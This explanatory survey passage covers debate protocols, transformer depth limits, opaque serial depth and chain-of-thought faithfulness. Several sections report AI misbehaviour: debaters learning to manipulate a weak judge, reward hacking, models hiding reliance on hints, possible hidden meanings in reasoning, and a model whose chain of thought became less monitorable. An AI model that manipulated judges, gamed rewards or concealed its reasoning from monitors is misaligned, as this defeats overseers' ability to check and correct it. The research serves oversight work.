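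The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong. It defined stability using the conditional probability of one subclaim given others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and repaired the error. The corrected version, which appeared in July 2026, uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Checking a sample of human judgments

Under a similar condition, the second player is unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi point out that debate assumes two players of equal ability, suitable incentives, and honesty from one of them. They construct proofs with a single prover for computations that consult people and are what they call robust, meaning that the result stays the same when a small fraction of the people's answers change.

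The prover supplies all the questions and answers, and the verifier asks people a random sample of the questions. If 1% of the answers are false, a sample of 100 misses them all about 37% of the time, and a sample of 500 less than 1% of the time. The sample size needed depends on the fraction of errors the computation can tolerate, not on the computation's length. It is harder to check that the prover asked the right questions, because later questions may depend on earlier answers. The prover therefore has to commit to all the answers at the start, then prove that each sampled question follows correctly from them.

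Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no such method can work for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, as the parity of 1,000 human judgments does, the verifier has to check every answer. A scored checklist is robust to a few wrong answers when a case passes by a wide margin, but not when the case is close to the pass mark. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a computation more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people. This corrects random slips but wouldn't help with errors of judgment that most people share.

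They also give a proof for oracles that are low-degree polynomials, where one query to the oracle is enough. A standard conversion puts a database in this form, but there is no reason to think human judgment has such a form.

### Debate in training

Experiments are needed to show whether trained models behave like the players in these theorems. In the first test, by Irving and colleagues, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels.

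*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weaker judge gives more accurate scores for training a stronger model when it sees a debate than when it sees the answer alone or the advice of a single consultant. It finds that debate helps. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in skill between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method became less reliable as the supervised system grew stronger.

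*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models to debate mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without giving better answers, but accuracy levelled off below what training on known correct answers achieved. When one player had given a flawed solution, the other learned to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots considerably more easily than it learned to convince the judge of the right solution. The study concludes that current models will learn to manipulate the judge unless the rules restrict them. Mathematics problems have definite answers, and the study warns that debate may work differently on questions of value or on work that people find hard to evaluate.

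## Transformers and written reasoning, 2022 to 2026

Debate and single-prover proofs need someone to write out a long computation in steps. Language models already do something similar when they produce a chain of thought before answering. These written steps matter because, as theorems proved since 2022 show, a transformer without them is a shallow network in the complexity-theoretic sense.

### One pass through a transformer

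A transformer represents each token in a text as a list of numbers and updates all the lists in every layer. In each update, attention first gives every position a weighted average of numbers from other positions, with larger weights for positions that match better. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token, which completes a forward pass. The number of layers is the same whether the text has ten tokens or a million.

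Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer's forward pass on n tokens can solve only problems in TC0 if its numbers have O(log n) binary digits. That is enough digits to label every position in the text; 20 digits can label a million tokens. The feed-forward network at each position reads only O(log n) bits in total, so a lookup table for it has polynomial size. Only attention combines all n positions, and threshold gates can add n short numbers in constant depth. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be simulated by a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any practical model uses.

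Real models have fixed precision, which is more restrictive. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) states that a transformer whose precision does not grow with input length n can solve only problems in AC0. Parity is outside AC0, so no such model can compute the parity of arbitrarily long strings in one pass.

The consequences of the TC0 result are less certain because they depend on the unproved assumption that TC0 does not contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. If that assumption is true, a transformer cannot solve some problems in one pass when the inputs are long. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations.

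The result also implies little about inputs of ordinary length. Suppose five cups stand in a row and the text lists many rearrangements of them. Researchers widely believe that finding the final order is outside TC0. But a network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, which halves the list each time, so 1,000 rearrangements take ten rounds. In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) used this idea for a harder task, in which k rearrangements given in the input alternate with k others stored in the weights. Their transformer needs log₂ k + 1 layers, or 11 for k = 1,024.

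Wang and colleagues also studied whether training can find this solution. If every example involves all k rearrangements, a statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries or examples in k. If the data also include shorter chains of one, two, four and so on, gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples. As with deep quadratic functions, training succeeds when the data provide a separate signal for each intermediate result.

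### What written steps add

A model with a chain of thought appends each new token to the text and reads it in the next pass, so a result from the last layer can become an input to the first. In the cups example, the model can write down the new order after each rearrangement and has to apply only one rearrangement per pass.

Feng and colleagues showed in 2023 that written steps let transformers solve a modular arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve in one pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps. The table combines their results with a tighter limit that Kolaitis and Sengupta report for the second row.

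| Written steps for n input tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to n | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cups, but nothing that takes much more than n² time |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each token the transformer writes records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves so far to get the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the machine's last visit there and look up the symbol it wrote. It therefore needs only one token per step of the machine. The construction assumes an idealized form of attention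 and a slightly modified way of normalizing the numbers in each layer.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives a result more closely related to flattening. With T written steps, a transformer of constant depth and precision can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can. Its chain of thought lists the gates' values in order, and attention retrieves the earlier values that each gate needs. The chain of thought is therefore a list with references, and its length is proportional to the circuit's size.

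*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers with r^(1+ε) chain-of-thought steps can solve problems that transformers with O(r) steps cannot. Known conversions between transformers and Turing machines already implied a gap between r steps and r⁹. The proof narrows this gap by padding the input with blank symbols, so that the same computation takes fewer steps relative to the input's length. If r^(1+ε) steps solved nothing new, padding would show that r^(1+2ε) steps solved nothing new either, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict the gap at r⁹.

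Some tasks require many steps. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) shows that the chain of thought needed to apply functions repeatedly grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size.

### Transformers with one layer too few

All these limits on a single pass depend on unproved assumptions about TC0 or on fixed precision. In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved the first limit for several layers that needs no such assumption. It applies to decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which no position can read later ones.

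The task resembles following a journey through timetables. The prompt gives a timetable for each leg, starting with the last, and then the starting station and the line the traveller takes on each leg. The model must name the final station, which requires looking up one leg at a time. It cannot combine two legs in advance because the positions holding the timetables have no access to the choice of lines, which comes later.

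A transformer with L + 1 layers can follow a chain of L steps with a number of parameters that grows only like a power of log n, while one with L layers needs a number that grows like a power of n. One layer is enough if the model writes down each intermediate result. About log L layers would be enough if positions could read in both directions.

The proof divides the prompt among players who exchange short messages for L rounds. Players with later parts can question those with earlier parts, but the earlier players never remember the questions. Chen and colleagues show that many different timetables for the last leg produce the same messages, so the final player cannot always name the right station.

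The proof depends on the transformer reading in only one direction. Proving a similar bound for transformers that read in both directions would imply a breakthrough on threshold circuits, much as Vardi and Shamir found for ReLU networks.

The bound is extremely weak at practical sizes. For a model with L layers and a prompt of n tokens, it applies only when the number of attention heads, times the dimension of each, times the digits of precision, is at most n^(2^(−4L)). With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so the bound rules out a model for which this product is 1,000 only if the prompt has at least 10^768 tokens.

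*InfoFlow* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger gap between one layer and two. The target function depends on the smallest inner product between any two vectors in a sequence of length T. With two layers, the first can find the smallest inner product for each vector, and the second can find the smallest of these. This takes on the order of 1/ε parameters for accuracy ε. A single layer needs at least on the order of (1/ε)^k parameters, where k grows in proportion to T. For a single attention head of dimension 6 and a sequence of 82 vectors, k is 9. Ignoring constants, an accuracy of 0.1 then takes about a billion parameters with one layer and about ten with two.

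*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that adding layers keeps increasing what transformers can express, provided they round their numbers to fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. The paper shows that these transformers are equivalent to programs in C-RASP, a small language for counting, and that deeper programs can express more. In its experiments, the theory predicted how many layers a transformer needs to handle inputs longer than those it was trained on.

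### The depth between written steps

A chain of thought makes part of a computation visible, but each token still comes from a full forward pass that nobody can read. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure of how much sequential work fits between readable points. They describe the system as a circuit in which each gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They then mark the values that a person can read, such as tokens. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids marked values, in the shallowest polynomial-size circuit that computes the same function. Without the size limit, an exponentially large table of answers could make almost any computation look shallow.

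Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes two sequential steps. Each unit in the second layer multiplies four values by weights in parallel, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and applies a ReLU, which takes four steps. The output takes three steps, one for multiplication and two for addition. The opaque serial depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network has only three layers by the usual count.

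Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Google's open Gemma 3 models, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Each layer contributes between 169 and 199 sequential operations, many of them from adding long lists of numbers in pairs. Summing 1,152 numbers, the width of the smallest model, counts as 11 sequential operations, but these are not really 11 steps of reasoning.

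These figures are ceilings and do not show that a model uses the depth. They depend only on the model's design, so a network with random weights gets the same figure as a trained one. They also measure one particular circuit. A shallower circuit may compute the same function, but finding the shallowest is generally intractable. The experiments on deleting and skipping layers suggest that trained language models leave much of their depth unused. The ceilings are still informative because a task that needs more sequential steps than they allow must leave some trace in the written text.

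Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, have lower depth than ordinary ones. The evidence is weak because the models they compared also differed in number of layers and length of text. Their automatic calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B with 48 layers and a text of 128,000 tokens.

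A model's design matters much more when information can flow from one token to the next without becoming text. In the table, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens, and D is the width.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with a readable chain of thought | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden values from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
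| Latent reasoning, which feeds hidden values back in place of written tokens | L × (log T + log D) × the number of hidden steps |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No limit |

### Which intermediate values count as readable

The measured depth can change greatly depending on what counts as readable by a person. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, instead of writing one token at a time. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and vectors that summarize the alternatives for each position.

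In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated an upper bound of 608,016 if these intermediate states count as unreadable and 23,571 if they count as readable. The bound for the matching Gemma 4 model, which writes tokens in order, is 21,235. The 608,016 figure assumes all 48 revisions, but DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third.

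Engels and colleagues tested which figure is fairer by removing everything from the vectors except the eight most probable tokens at each position. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. Keeping only tokens with a probability above 3% worked equally well, and most of the tokens they examined were guesses at nearby parts of the final text. The information the model needs between revisions therefore seems to fit into readable tokens.

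Readable states may still leave the reasoning unclear. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a state that reads "The answer is 8", followed by one that reads "The answer is 7", with no reason given for the change. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma sometimes worked on later parts of an answer before earlier ones, which also makes its reasoning harder to follow.

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A value counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images. Later training must not add new kinds of output or turn the old ones into a code for something else. This rules out DiffusionGemma's vectors. It also rules out blends of several candidate tokens fed back into the model, which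 Brown-Cohen and colleagues would accept as readable.

The standard sets strict requirements for a model's design but looser ones for what the model writes, so a chain of thought that has become garbled through ordinary training still counts as readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose this rule so that developers can determine a model's depth before training it.

They also allow more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit values, in circuits of up to 10^26 gates. This reduces the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to 1,954. For a standard transformer, the depth by this measure is roughly

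L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Sixty layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of about a million tokens give 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. Doubling the width adds only 240 to this, while doubling the number of layers doubles it.

No open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, and Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it will double only every three to four years if current trends continue. Latent reasoning would increase depth much faster. A model like Gemma 3 1B that took 1,000 hidden steps would have a depth of about two million.

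Two models have unusually high depth per layer. Kimi-K3 uses a form of attention that passes on a hidden state, which Sheffield and colleagues consider somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is deep mainly because every layer repeats a small normalization many times. The repetitions add about 12,200 to its depth, but each involves only 16 numbers and no learned weights, so there could hardly be any reasoning hidden in them. Sheffield and colleagues regard the model's high depth as a flaw in their measure.

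### Whether the written steps report the computation

The theorems show that written steps can carry a computation, but not that the steps mean what they appear to mean. A chain of thought is called faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. One common test adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Yanda Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, disclosed their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Copying a hint takes very little sequential work, so the model does not need to write it down.

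*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, in which chains of thought tended to be faithful when the model needed them to perform well. This fits the theory, since a computation too deep for one pass has to go through the text. The same paper cites Boppana and colleagues, who found in 2026 that models often keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer, so that the later steps look like part of the derivation but contribute nothing to it.

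*Lie to Me* (2026) describes evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, although the comparison used only one kind of hint, on multiple-choice questions. It also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader of the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. A chain of thought can omit the factor that mattered most even if every step it includes is accurate.

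A more direct check is to change a fact that the chain of thought names as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes this method. It can expose a false reason, but each reason given needs a new test.

Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning can test it for hidden meanings. If the exact wording carries information, paraphrasing should destroy that information and make the model's answers worse. Sheffield and colleagues describe a test from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, in which training a model on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original reasoning. In another study they cite, rewording a model's reasoning as it worked made its answers moderately worse, partly because the rewording removed expressions of doubt. A model that used hidden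 meanings only rarely could pass either test.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than those of the company's earlier models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that Astra's computation was less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think that Astra may still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, and that this may have contributed to the decline in monitorability, but the cause remains unclear.
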